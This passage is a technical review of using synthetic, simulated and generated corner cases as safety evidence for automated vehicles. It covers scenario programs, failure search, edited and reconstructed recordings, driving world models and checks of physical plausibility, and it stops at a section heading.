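# Synthetic and simulated corner cases as safety evidence, and the sim-to-real gap

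## Why rare real inputs are replaced by synthetic ones, and what that can show

A corner case is a rare input or combination of conditions that a system may handle badly. Developers of automated vehicles, robots and other machine-learning systems need to know how their products behave in such cases, but they have few or no recordings of many of them. So they build the inputs with scenario programs, simulators or generative models, and cite the results as evidence of safety. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in an artificial case and in its real counterpart. The value of the evidence depends heavily on the size of that gap and on which cases the developers thought to build.

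### A wheelchair user in the road

People in wheelchairs cross streets every day, but they hardly appear in driving data. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The team picked the scenes by hand, favouring rare objects and dangerous situations. Even so, a tally of the labels in *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes around wheelchair users and 208,240 around adult pedestrians. Each box marks one object in one frame, and annotators labelled two frames per second, so a wheelchair in view for a whole scene would produce about 40 boxes. All 503 boxes could therefore come from as few as 13 wheelchairs.

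For the dataset's detection benchmark, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, including wheelchairs, strollers and ambulances. This was statistically reasonable, because a handful of wheelchairs is too few for a stable score, but it means a detector could miss every wheelchair in the test set and lose no points.

Collecting more recordings is slow. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or roughly one mile in 3,000 of the original logs. That total includes all kinds of difficulty, from construction zones to loose furniture, so wheelchair users at dusk would be a small fraction of it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*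 (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, notes that a software change can require new evidence, and that road testing exposes other road users to the failures testers hope to find. It puts the distance needed to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

The other option is to stage the case. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with mobility aids in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal because they knew of no public dataset that showed a range of these aids in use outdoors. Graduate students who did not use mobility aids themselves took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes while a camera on a four-metre pole recorded them. This produced more than 28,000 labelled images, but they show only those few devices in one car park on one day. The images also don't test a vehicle,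 and to find out whether a car brakes for a wheelchair user, someone has to drive it at a volunteer or a dummy. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes such physical set-ups as realistic but expensive, hard to scale and dangerous in some scenarios.

A simulator removes most of these obstacles. It can run the same crossing a thousand times overnight, with a different speed or sun angle each time, without injuring anyone. Even after nearly 200 million driverless miles, Waymo (2026) describes some events as almost impossible to capture at scale in reality, and reports that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds.

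### Terms

A synthetic case is a test input that a program made wholly or partly, while a recorded case is captured from the real world. Much current work on synthetic cases starts from recordings. *CARLA-GS* (Huang, Ma and Ke, 2026), for example, rebuilds a real driving scene as an editable three-dimensional model, computes new vehicle movements in a physics simulator, and renders the altered scene from the car's point of view. A simulated case is a synthetic case that runs over time in a simulator. The generator is whatever produces the cases, including the people who configure it. It can produce many kinds of case. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) groups corner cases into several levels, from changes in sensor signal or appearance, through unusual objects, to rare scene layouts and dangerous interactions between road users.

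The system under test is the one whose safety is in question. In the wheelchair example, it could be an object detector that receives single images, or the whole car. Zhong and colleagues point out that tests of single components scale well but miss interactions between components. A detector may find the wheelchair in nine frames out of ten, while the planning software, which decides where the car goes, discards the object each time the detector misses it.

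Whole-car tests usually have to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what it senses next. A recording is fixed, so if the car that made it drove straight on and the system under test brakes, the next frame still shows the view from a car that did not brake. According to Zhong and colleagues, replayed recordings become unrealistic once the car departs from its original path, as it does when it avoids a collision.

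An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also includes restrictions on geography and time of day. Whether a condition is rare depends on the domain. Snow, for example, is a corner case for a taxi service in Singapore but normal in winter for one in Oslo. The EU rules also require manufacturers to cover "critical scenarios", which include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

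The results of this testing go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft United Nations regulation that relies on the safety case and sets no single numerical pass mark. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

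### Four claims from one set of runs

A developer with 10,000 simulated wheelchair crossings can use them to find failures, to decide whether a system passes or fails, or to estimate its risk in operation. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that each purpose calls for different evidence, and that different flaws in the simulator may matter for each.

The **fault claim** is that the system has a defect. One failing case can establish it, and the tester may choose that case by any means, including an algorithm that searches for the worst conditions. How often the case occurs on real roads doesn't matter at this stage. The simulator must accurately reproduce whatever triggered the failure, but nearly everything else in the simulation can be inaccurate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call this kind of work debug testing, a term from software engineering, in *On the Need for a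 Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

The **hazard claim** is that the system handles a specified hazard, such as a wheelchair user coming out from behind a parked van while the car approaches at up to 50 km/h in daylight. To test this claim, the tester has to turn the description into parameters with ranges, such as car speed, wheelchair speed and the width of the gap, and set a rule for what counts as a pass. The test cases then have to cover those ranges. Five parameters with ten values each already give 100,000 combinations, and the tester still has to assume that nothing unexpected happens between neighbouring values.

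The simulator has to be accurate in every property that could change the verdict, anywhere in the range, including properties that are easy to overlook. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that better image quality can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict near the threshold for braking. At 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulator that delivers camera frames a tenth of a second too early gives the car an extra 1.4 metres to stop.

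The **rate claim** is that the system's failure rate, per mile or per crossing, is below some number. The choice of cases matters as much as the simulator here, because the failure rate depends on exposure, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real operation. Suppose 1,000 simulated crossings all have low sun and a partly hidden wheelchair, and the car fails in 200 of them. Suppose also that these cases represent those conditions fairly and that the car never fails elsewhere. If the conditions arise in one real crossing out of 10,000, the car fails in one crossing out of 50,000. If they arise in one out of ten, the same simulated results mean that it fails in one out of 50. A rate claim therefore needs cases drawn at their real frequencies, or a defensible way to reweight them afterwards. It also needs a simulator that correctly predicts how often the system fails, as well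 as whether it can fail.

A team can fix hundreds of software faults and barely lower the failure rate, if those faults are rarely triggered. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults were so obscure that each would appear, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. They add that ordinary mileage, though slow, tends to reveal the faults that users will actually meet.

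The **completeness claim** is that the tests have covered all relevant hazards. Developers seldom state it outright, but they imply something like it whenever they argue from "the car passed every test in our catalogue" to "the car is safe in its operational design domain". The claim requires a complete list of hazards, which no simulator can supply, however faithful. Full coverage doesn't supply one either, because it includes only the parameters that somebody chose to vary. Zhao and colleagues add that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, since coverage measures which inputs the testers tried and does not translate into a probability of failure. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any broken part, separates unknown hazardous scenarios from known ones for much the same reason.

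A list of corner cases can easily be incomplete. In the staged dataset from Montréal, Liu and colleagues use separate labels for a person alone in a wheelchair, a person pushing someone else in one, and a person pushing an empty one. A test designer who wrote only "wheelchair user" in the catalogue would probably never generate the empty chair, or learn whether the car mistakes it for an occupied one.

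### Why a simulated failure is worth more than a simulated pass

When the car hits the wheelchair in simulation, the engineers know the speeds, the light and the moment at which the detector lost the object, so they can test whether the same failure happens outside the simulator. They can rebuild the crossing on a test track with a dummy, or show the detector photographs of real wheelchairs in the same light. If the failure appears again, they have confirmed the fault, and the quality of the simulator no longer matters. Even a crude simulator is useful if it produces fifty suspected faults and three turn out to be real.

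A simulated pass gives no similar lead to follow up. The only direct way to check it is to run the same case in reality, with the expense and danger that the simulation was supposed to avoid. Without that check, the pass is evidence only to the extent that the simulation is accurate in the ways that matter for that case. More runs do not help much because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, repetition reduces sampling uncertainty but not systematic modelling errors. If the simulated wheelchair is easier to see than a real one, every run repeats that error.

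Engineers cannot always confirm a simulated failure on the track, since some crashes are too dangerous to rebuild. If a failure does not recur there, the system may still be at fault, because the two runs may have differed slightly or the failure may occur only one time in five. Still, synthetic cases support fault claims well. They support hazard and rate claims less well, because most of the evidence for those claims consists of passes, and someone has to show separately that the passes are credible.

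### False confidence and false alarm

A simulator can produce false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or a false alarm, when it fails in simulation but would pass in reality. Suppose the simulated wheelchair is a solid block that strongly reflects the car's lidar pulses, while the real one is thin tubing that reflects few of them. The car stops in the simulator but doesn't stop on the street, so the test gives false confidence. A false alarm occurs if the simulated road has too little grip and the car slides into the wheelchair, although the real car would have stopped well short of it.

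The two errors have very unequal consequences. A false alarm wastes engineering time and may lead a company to reject or rework a sound system. False confidence leaves a real failure in a vehicle certified as having passed. Developers can reduce false confidence with stricter criteria, such as requiring the simulated car to stop two metres short of the wheelchair when one would be enough, but this raises the number of false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask that evaluations report how often each error occurs and state which one a method is meant to minimise. A single figure for "agreement with reality" can hide the difference. If the real car passes 98 of 100 crossings and the simulated car passes all 100, the agreement is 98 percent, but the simulator has missed both real failures.

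### Transfer and imagination

The question of transfer is how often the verdict on a synthetic case matches the verdict on the corresponding real case. Researchers can measure this, at least for the kinds of case where running both versions is practical. But people use synthetic cases precisely where real ones are scarce, so the comparisons tend to come from milder situations than the ones in which the evidence has to hold.

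Even with a perfect simulator, synthetic cases might not reveal hazards that their designers had not already imagined. Waymo's generator draws on a model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo reports that it can produce situations its cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. This widens the range of scenes testers can simulate, but these scenes come from written prompts, so an engineer has to think of each hazard first. The generator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, which loosens this restriction somewhat because a camera records things that nobody thought to ask for.

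## Generating the cases with scenario programs, search and generative models

Turning "a wheelchair user crossing at dusk" into a test case requires a speed and path for the wheelchair, behavior for the other traffic, and something for the car's cameras and lidar to record. Generators differ in how many of these details a person specifies and how many come from an algorithm or training data.

Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, perhaps with a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one exact value, and it is the only kind that can be run. They also sort the parameters into five layers: the road and its surface, signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects and their movements, and weather and light. Most of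 the tools they tabulate vary the movements of objects, and fewer vary the road. Anything the tester doesn't make a parameter stays the same in every test.

### Writing the scenario as a program

Scenic is a programming language for writing logical scenarios. A Scenic program specifies the objects in a scene, how they behave and the range of each free parameter, and software then samples concrete scenarios from it. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic to test Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on.

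To build the simulated setting, the team first drove around a test site in California, collected hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data, and turned it into a textured three-dimensional model. They then marked the lanes, crossings, signs and speed limits. The Scenic program set the starting positions and gave the pedestrian a straight path and a speed of 1 metre per second. Three parameters could vary, with every value in their ranges equally likely. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car began to move, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and stood still for 1 to 3 seconds.

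They also had to define a failure, and counted any run in which the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so the rule requires a larger gap at the side than at the front. A run fails if the pedestrian is 2.4 metres from the car's centre, whether that is 30 centimetres from the bumper or almost a metre and a half from the door.

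A tool called VerifAI drew values for the three parameters, ran each test in a simulator and checked the rule. It generated 1,294 tests, and the car broke the rule in 2 percent of them, or about 26. Most of the failures formed one cluster, and some others occurred at long starting delays. Fremont and colleagues concluded that a few hand-picked tests would not have revealed this pattern. When the team repeated two of the failures on a test track, the real car came too close in five of eight runs.

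The 2 percent figure depends on the ranges the team chose. If they had let the starting delay run to 23 seconds, and the car had passed all the additional cases, the figure would have fallen to about 1 percent with no change in the car. It therefore estimates how often Apollo fails with hesitating pedestrians only if the cases are reweighted to match how real pedestrians behave.

The test equipment also limited the choice of parameters. The team wanted the pedestrian to set off when the car came within a given distance, but the device that pulled the dummy across the test track could not do this, so they used a time delay instead. As a result, the simulated pedestrian does not react to the car. Real pedestrians often hesitate when a car approaches, and may step back or hurry when it slows down.

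Random sampling also covers the parameter space more sparsely as parameters are added. Running 1,294 tests is equivalent to using a grid of about 11 values per parameter when there are three parameters, but little more than three values per parameter when there are six.

### Searching for failures

About 98 percent of the runs in the pedestrian study ended in a pass. A search algorithm can reduce the number of passing runs by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. It needs a score that distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one to do this.

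In falsification, the usual score is robustness, which measures how far a run is from breaking the rule. For the pedestrian it is simply

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2.5$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres between the two centres at time $t$. A positive value is a pass and a negative value is a failure. In one of the simulated failures the car came within 1.91 metres, which gives −0.59. In one of the passes it stayed 4.05 metres away, which gives 1.55. More complicated rules also reduce to one number: "always" takes the lowest value over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two values. The algorithm then looks for the parameters that make $\rho$ as small as possible. Zhong and colleagues list tools that do this kind of search with simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisation. Fremont and colleagues kept to random sampling, but used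 the scores to pick clear failures, marginal passes and comfortable passes for the track.

A person still supplies the ranges and the rule. If the ranges allow bizarre behaviour, the search will probably find it, because it often produces the worst scores. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Almost any driver could crash in this case, so testers learn little about the system from it.

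Their alternative, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure. At each time step $t$ the simulator is in a state $s_t$, and the environment produces a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of pace. A model $p$ gives the probability of each disturbance. If $E$ is the set of failure states and the run ends at time $T$, the goal is

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

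Lee and colleagues solve this with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. Here the algorithm controls the disturbances. It receives a fixed reward if the run ends in failure and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed, which helps it improve before it has found any failures. At every other step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it can gain more reward only by finding a more likely one.

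Suppose the car hits the pedestrian in two situations. In one, the pedestrian pauses twice, and each pause has a probability of one in ten, for a combined probability of one in 100. In the other, the pedestrian sprints at the car, which has a probability of one in 10,000. Falsification returns the sprint if it brings the centres of the car and pedestrian closer together, while adaptive stress testing returns the two pauses because they are more likely.

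The method works without access to the internals of the system under test. The simulator only has to report whether a failure occurred, how close the run came to one and how probable each step was, and to accept a random seed so that the algorithm can repeat a run. Lee and colleagues could therefore test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, which they received as compiled software. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them, which helps to check whether an update has introduced new faults. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found failures of higher probability than the earlier tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

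"Most likely" here means most likely according to $p$, which experts write or developers fit to data. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. In a simulator with ten steps per second, a pedestrian's single decision to stand still for two seconds can then count as 20 separate coincidences, unless the modeller makes the decision part of the simulator's state. The search would then pass over a common behaviour because the model assigns it a very low probability.

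Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that in practice adaptive stress testing still tends to find failures that no action by the car could have prevented, and to find the same types repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

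### Learning how traffic moves

Another way to keep a search away from bizarre behaviour is to learn from recordings how road users normally move. Much recent work does this with diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until plausible paths for all the road users remain. At each step the tester can push the paths towards a chosen objective, such as a shorter gap between two cars. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several variants, including DiffScene, which learns to generate safe traffic from natural driving data and then adds objectives that make it dangerous, and CCDiff, which alters only the few road users who matter to the conflict.

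Many generators combine all their goals into one weighted sum. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a car is meant to cut in at a short gap. The sum includes both "the other car cuts in close" and "the car under test stays safe", so the optimiser can satisfy the safety goal by moving the other car away, which cancels the cut-in. Or the test car brakes and the other car adjusts to its braking, until the other car has cut in and stopped in the road.

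Their remedy divides the work more strictly. A person describes the scenario in words, and a language model turns the description into temporal-logic rules, each of which names the one road user it may move. A checker returns faulty drafts for repair. The optimiser then computes the cut-in against a test car that has not yet reacted, holds that manoeuvre fixed, and computes how the test car could respond. Finally, a program rejects the result if it breaks any of the same rules. The computed response also addresses the problem that Corso and colleagues found by showing that the test car could have avoided a collision.

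Zeng and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes and on CommonRoad, another collection of traffic scenarios. The method's share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a weighted sum tuned separately for each scenario type. It produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent. Planners trained on data failed more often on the generated scenarios than on the originals.

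Other methods use learned models for different parts of scenario generation. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model drives both the test car and its opponent, then a diffusion model regenerates the paths of all the road users. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) presents a model that generates only the starting positions, on the grounds that most earlier methods copied these from recordings and changed only what happened next. Its scenes led to more collisions that were the test car's fault. *RiskFlow* (2026) replaces diffusion's repeated denoising with a single step to reduce computation.

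All these methods produce paths on a map. That is enough to test planning software, but a detector needs images or lidar data.

### Editing a real recording

A tester can make images by editing real photographs, most simply by pasting in an object. For example, the tester picks a cut-out of a wheelchair user and a position on the road, and a program scales the cut-out for its distance and blends the edges. The program can also write the label, because the object's position is already recorded. It doesn't automatically work out where the shadow should fall or which parked car should hide one of the wheelchair's wheels.

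Fog has a standard formula. For a point at distance $d$, with original colour $J$ and fog colour $A$, the new colour is

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. With a visibility of 50 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.06 per metre. A wheelchair 20 metres away then keeps 30 percent of its original contrast, and one 40 metres away keeps 9 percent. The tester chooses $\beta$, and the program needs the distance of every pixel, from lidar or from an estimate. If the estimate places the wheelchair on the wall behind it, the wheelchair gets too much fog.

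A tester using a generative model writes an instruction such as "heavy rain at night" or marks a region to replace, and the model fills in the pixels without needing a formula. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites work such as depth-aware image translation and a text-controlled diffusion model for three-dimensional object detection. Such a model can add reflections and headlight glare that nobody programmed, but it can also move a kerb or remove a distant pedestrian, which makes the original labels wrong.

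Testers can use edited images to test a detector without new labels. Zhong and colleagues describe tests that alter an image without changing its meaning and check whether the detector's output stays the same. If the detector finds a wheelchair in the original image but misses it once light fog is added, the detector may have a fault.

Editing a camera image changes only that image. The lidar data still come from a clear day, and the road is still dry. Making the road look wet therefore doesn't lengthen the car's stopping distance, as a real wet road would. For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the formula in Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet.

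Vassilev and colleagues worked mainly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where they could vary weather, sun angle, hidden objects and distance together. They tested whether five detection models could recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. Poor light, for example from fog or low sun, had the greatest effect, and performance fell further when the sign was also partly hidden.

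### Rebuilding a recorded drive

An edited recording still can't change when the car brakes. For that, the generator has to show the scene from positions where the camera never was, which neural reconstruction makes possible. The most common technique today is 3D Gaussian splatting, which fills the scene with many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs, then adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from them match the recorded frames. CARLA-GS, described in section 1, works this way.

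A person picks a recorded drive and decides how the vehicles should move in the simulation. Nearly everything else comes from the recording, including the cracks in the pavement and the shop signs. This suits questions about a known event, such as whether new software would have braked earlier in a recent near miss.

The method breaks down away from the recorded path because the adjustment corrects only errors visible in the recorded frames. During a drive, the cameras move along roughly a single line. Blobs at the wrong depth can still look right from every point on that line, but they separate into smears when the viewpoint shifts three metres to the side. If a parked van hid part of the pavement throughout the drive, the recording does not show what was behind it. Waymo reports such "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original.

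This is a problem for safety testing because the car leaves its recorded path when it does something new, like swerving around the wheelchair. A failure after that point may come from the damaged picture. A basic reconstruction of a drive at noon also has the noon shadows in its colours, so it can't easily show the same street at dusk.

### Generating the whole world frame by frame

In this field, a world model is a generative model that produces sensor data frame by frame in response to the car's actions. It fills gaps in a scene with content that is plausible given its training data, so it can keep producing data where a reconstruction fails.

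In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments (the current version is *Genie 4*). Genie 3's training videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained it further to produce lidar output that matches the sensors on its cars.

Engineers can control it in three ways. Driving actions determine where the car goes, so engineers can rerun a recorded encounter to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. A scene layout sets the roads, traffic signals and other road users. Text changes the weather or time of day, or describes a whole scene from scratch. Waymo also has a more efficient version for longer simulations, because it is hard to keep picture quality stable as a run goes on.

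Waymo's announcement consists mostly of short clips and three-dimensional views of lidar output. They include a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and the car evading a wrong-way driver. The clips show that the model can generate such scenes for several cameras and lidar, and that it responds to the three kinds of control. Waymo does not say how it chose the clips. It also gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar data match real data, how often the model's output departs from an instruction, or how often its driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one.

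Waymo should be able to produce some of these figures. Its model can regenerate a recorded drive along its original route, so engineers could compare the output frame by frame with the real sensor data. The simulated elephant probably has no real scan to compare with, and its lidar image was presumably extrapolated from video and from lidar scans of other things. Waymo writes that these simulations create "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but readers can't judge that from the announcement.

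*Apollo World* (2026), a technical report from November, describes Baidu's own system in much more detail. At each step of an Apollo World simulation, the driving software chooses an action. One model then predicts how every other road user will move next, given their past movements, their destinations, the map and that action. A second model turns the new positions into images from ten cameras and scans from four lidars, which the driving software uses to choose its next action. Where Baidu has a Gaussian reconstruction of the place, the second model can use it as a guide to the real geometry and appearance. Elsewhere it works from a layout of lanes and boxes. Testers can give the road users new destinations, make them more or less aggressive, and describe the weather in words. They can also let the car complete a whole taxi trip.

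Baidu measured how a test car's collision rate changes when other road users react to it. The car avoided collisions in 92.32 percent of ordinary scenes when the traffic was a recording that did not react to the car, and in 98.94 percent when the traffic did react. In a set of recorded conflicts, the car collided in every replay but in about 6 percent of the reactive runs.

Many of the replay collisions were presumably false alarms, in which a recorded car followed its old path into a robotaxi that had now slowed down. But the figures would also improve if the simulated drivers were more careful than real ones, and there is some reason to suspect they are, because Baidu penalised the simulated road users for collisions in the last stage of training. Their collision rate fell from 1.51 to 0.60 percent, while their average distance from the recorded paths over four seconds grew slightly, from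 0.74 to 0.78 metres. If real drivers are less careful, tests with reactive traffic will make the robotaxi look safer than it is.

The aggressiveness setting has an even larger effect. In dense traffic, simulated road users collided with the test car in 2.1 percent of cases at the most conservative setting, 3.8 percent at the default and 15.6 percent at the most aggressive. The tester can therefore change the collision rate about sevenfold without changing the car. Apollo World can also override a simulated driver whose next move would cause a collision, although Baidu turned this off when it measured the simulated drivers' behaviour. Anyone citing a pass rate from such a system needs to state both settings and justify them with data on real drivers.

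The system's attraction is its speed, which Baidu puts at up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day (Sia, 2026, *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*). *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that each new version of Baidu's driving model requires more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. At that rate, the simulator could cover 700,000 kilometres in a week. Sia also reports that Baidu's criteria for a good world model include whether abilities learned in simulation transfer to the real world.

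Several other groups published driving world models in 2026, and many of them measure realism with two image-quality scores. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from a set of generated images and a set of real ones. FVD does the same for video. Lower scores are better, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) reports an FID of 7.04 and an FVD of 64.97 on nuScenes. Both scores describe a whole collection, and wheelchair users are so rare in nuScenes that a model could draw every one of them badly and hardly change its score. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, takes one benchmark to show that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

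A simulator should also match the car's own sensors. *ZYT-World* (2026) lists the number of cameras and their lenses, calibration and resolution among the things to reproduce, since the driving software may otherwise make perception errors that it would not make in the real car. Companies are already using such models for testing, before there are agreed measures of their accuracy. Xiaomi, for example, feeds the output of *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) to its driving software in closed-loop tests.

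### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Control | Realism | Main cost | Labels | Range of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario program | Exact, for every listed parameter | Limited by the simulator's graphics, physics and scripted behaviour | Building the map, objects and behaviours | Exact | What the team has modelled |
| Search for failures | Tester sets the goal, algorithm picks the values | Same as the simulator; may favour odd behaviour | Many runs, repeated for each new software version | Exact | Same as the simulator |
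| Edited recording | Good for single changes | High outside the edited area | Low per image | Inherited, but an edit can spoil them | Recorded scenes plus the edits |
| Reconstructed drive | Good near the recorded path | High near the path, poor far from it | A recording and a fitting run for each place | Mostly inherited from the recording | Places somebody has driven |
| World model | Loose with text, tighter with layouts | Convincing to look at, hard to verify | Training, then heavy computation for each run | Only as good as the match with the layout | Very wide |

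These methods differ in how reliable their labels are, which is easy to overlook. In an ordinary simulator, the program that draws the wheelchair also stores its position, so the label is correct by construction. *HelloWorld* (2026), a world model for driving, takes three-dimensional boxes as input, and a tester can use those boxes as labels. But the model may draw the wheelchair half a metre from its box, or leave it out. A scene generated from a text prompt has no boxes, so a person or another detector has to label it afterwards. If that detector has the same weaknesses as the system under test, the objects the system misses will go unlabelled.

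Control over the scenario matters most for a hazard claim. For the wheelchair user behind the parked van, a tester has to show which speeds, gaps and light levels the tests covered, and a scenario program records these directly. With a prompt such as "a wheelchair appears suddenly", the model sets the speed and the gap, and someone must measure them in the output. Control matters less for a fault claim, and a world model that produces a hundred strange wheelchairs may be the quickest way to find one that the detector misses.

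Developers can also combine the methods. A scenario program or a search can set the paths, and a world model can then generate the street around them in different weather, guided by a reconstruction where one exists. The tester keeps exact control of the movements and gets more varied images. But the wheelchair in the images has to follow the program's path. If it lags by two frames at ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved almost three metres, and the crossing tested is no longer the one in the program.

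## Checking that a generated case is possible, correctly labelled and repeatable

A test result on a generated case is informative only if the case could occur in the operational design domain, its label or expected behaviour is correct, and a second run gives the same result. Passes need checking as well as failures, because a defective case can produce either. For example, if a case is meant to include a wheelchair on a crossing but the world model leaves it out, the car drives over an empty crossing and the test is logged as a pass.

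### Could the case happen?

Search algorithms tend to find unavoidable crashes, and a short calculation can identify the clearest of them. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking as hard as the road allows needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $\mu$ is the friction between tyre and road and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, with $\mu$ around 0.8, this is about 12 metres. If the wheelchair comes out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a collision, even if the car reacts instantly. A full check must also cover whether steering could avoid the collision and whether the car should have slowed down before it reached the van. Collisions of this kind happen on real roads, so the tester should keep the case but not count it as a fault in the car.

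Impossible motion is harder to spot because it can look fine. Tyres limit the total acceleration of a car, whether it is braking, turning or both:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

where $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road and $a_y$ the acceleration across it. Suppose a generated video shows a car stopping from 50 km/h in 15 metres on a wet road with $\mu = 0.4$. That takes 6.4 m/s² of braking, and the road can supply only 3.9.

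*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 12 video world models. The reference videos combined CARLA's graphics with CarSim, a detailed simulator of vehicle motion, and varied the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre and road friction independently. Software estimated the car's motion from each generated video. The team scored how often that motion stayed within the friction limit, and whether it changed correctly when the road became more slippery or the car went faster. No model reached 92 percent of the reference videos' score on this part of the test. Scores for visual quality were only weakly related to scores for vehicle motion.

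Collisions allow further checks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, test whether momentum stays roughly constant through an impact and whether kinetic energy increases. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s hits an identical parked car, and both then roll forward at 8 m/s. Momentum has risen by 60 percent and kinetic energy by 28 percent, which is impossible. Errors after the impact don't affect whether the test records a collision, but they matter if it also scores the collision's severity.

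Generative models can also make objects appear, vanish or change shape. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) reports vehicles that merge with the background, and rare objects that are distorted or missing because the training data contain so few of them. Wheelchairs are therefore at particular risk of being distorted or left out. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* lists people with missing body parts, tornadoes on top of cars and extraterrestrials crossing the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* gives examples in which an unexpected road user joins the traffic while the surrounding vehicles and road stay stable. These show that a model can do this, but not how often it fails.

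Chen, Liu and colleagues check for such changes automatically with a tracker that gives each object an identity number. If an object has number $k$ in a fraction $f_k$ of its frames, its stability score is $\sum_k f_k^2$. A wheelchair that keeps the same number throughout scores 1. If its number changes after 60 of 100 frames, it scores 0.52. A low score may also mean that the tracker made a mistake, so someone should look at the clip. *WorldLens* (2025) adds measures of whether each object keeps its shape, colour and texture.

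These measures need the object to be in view, but the wheelchair in the parked-van test is hidden for several seconds. When it reappears, it should be the same wheelchair, further along its path. For *MemoBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 360 reference clips in which an object disappears from view while it is changing and has to return in its new state.

### Is the expected answer right?

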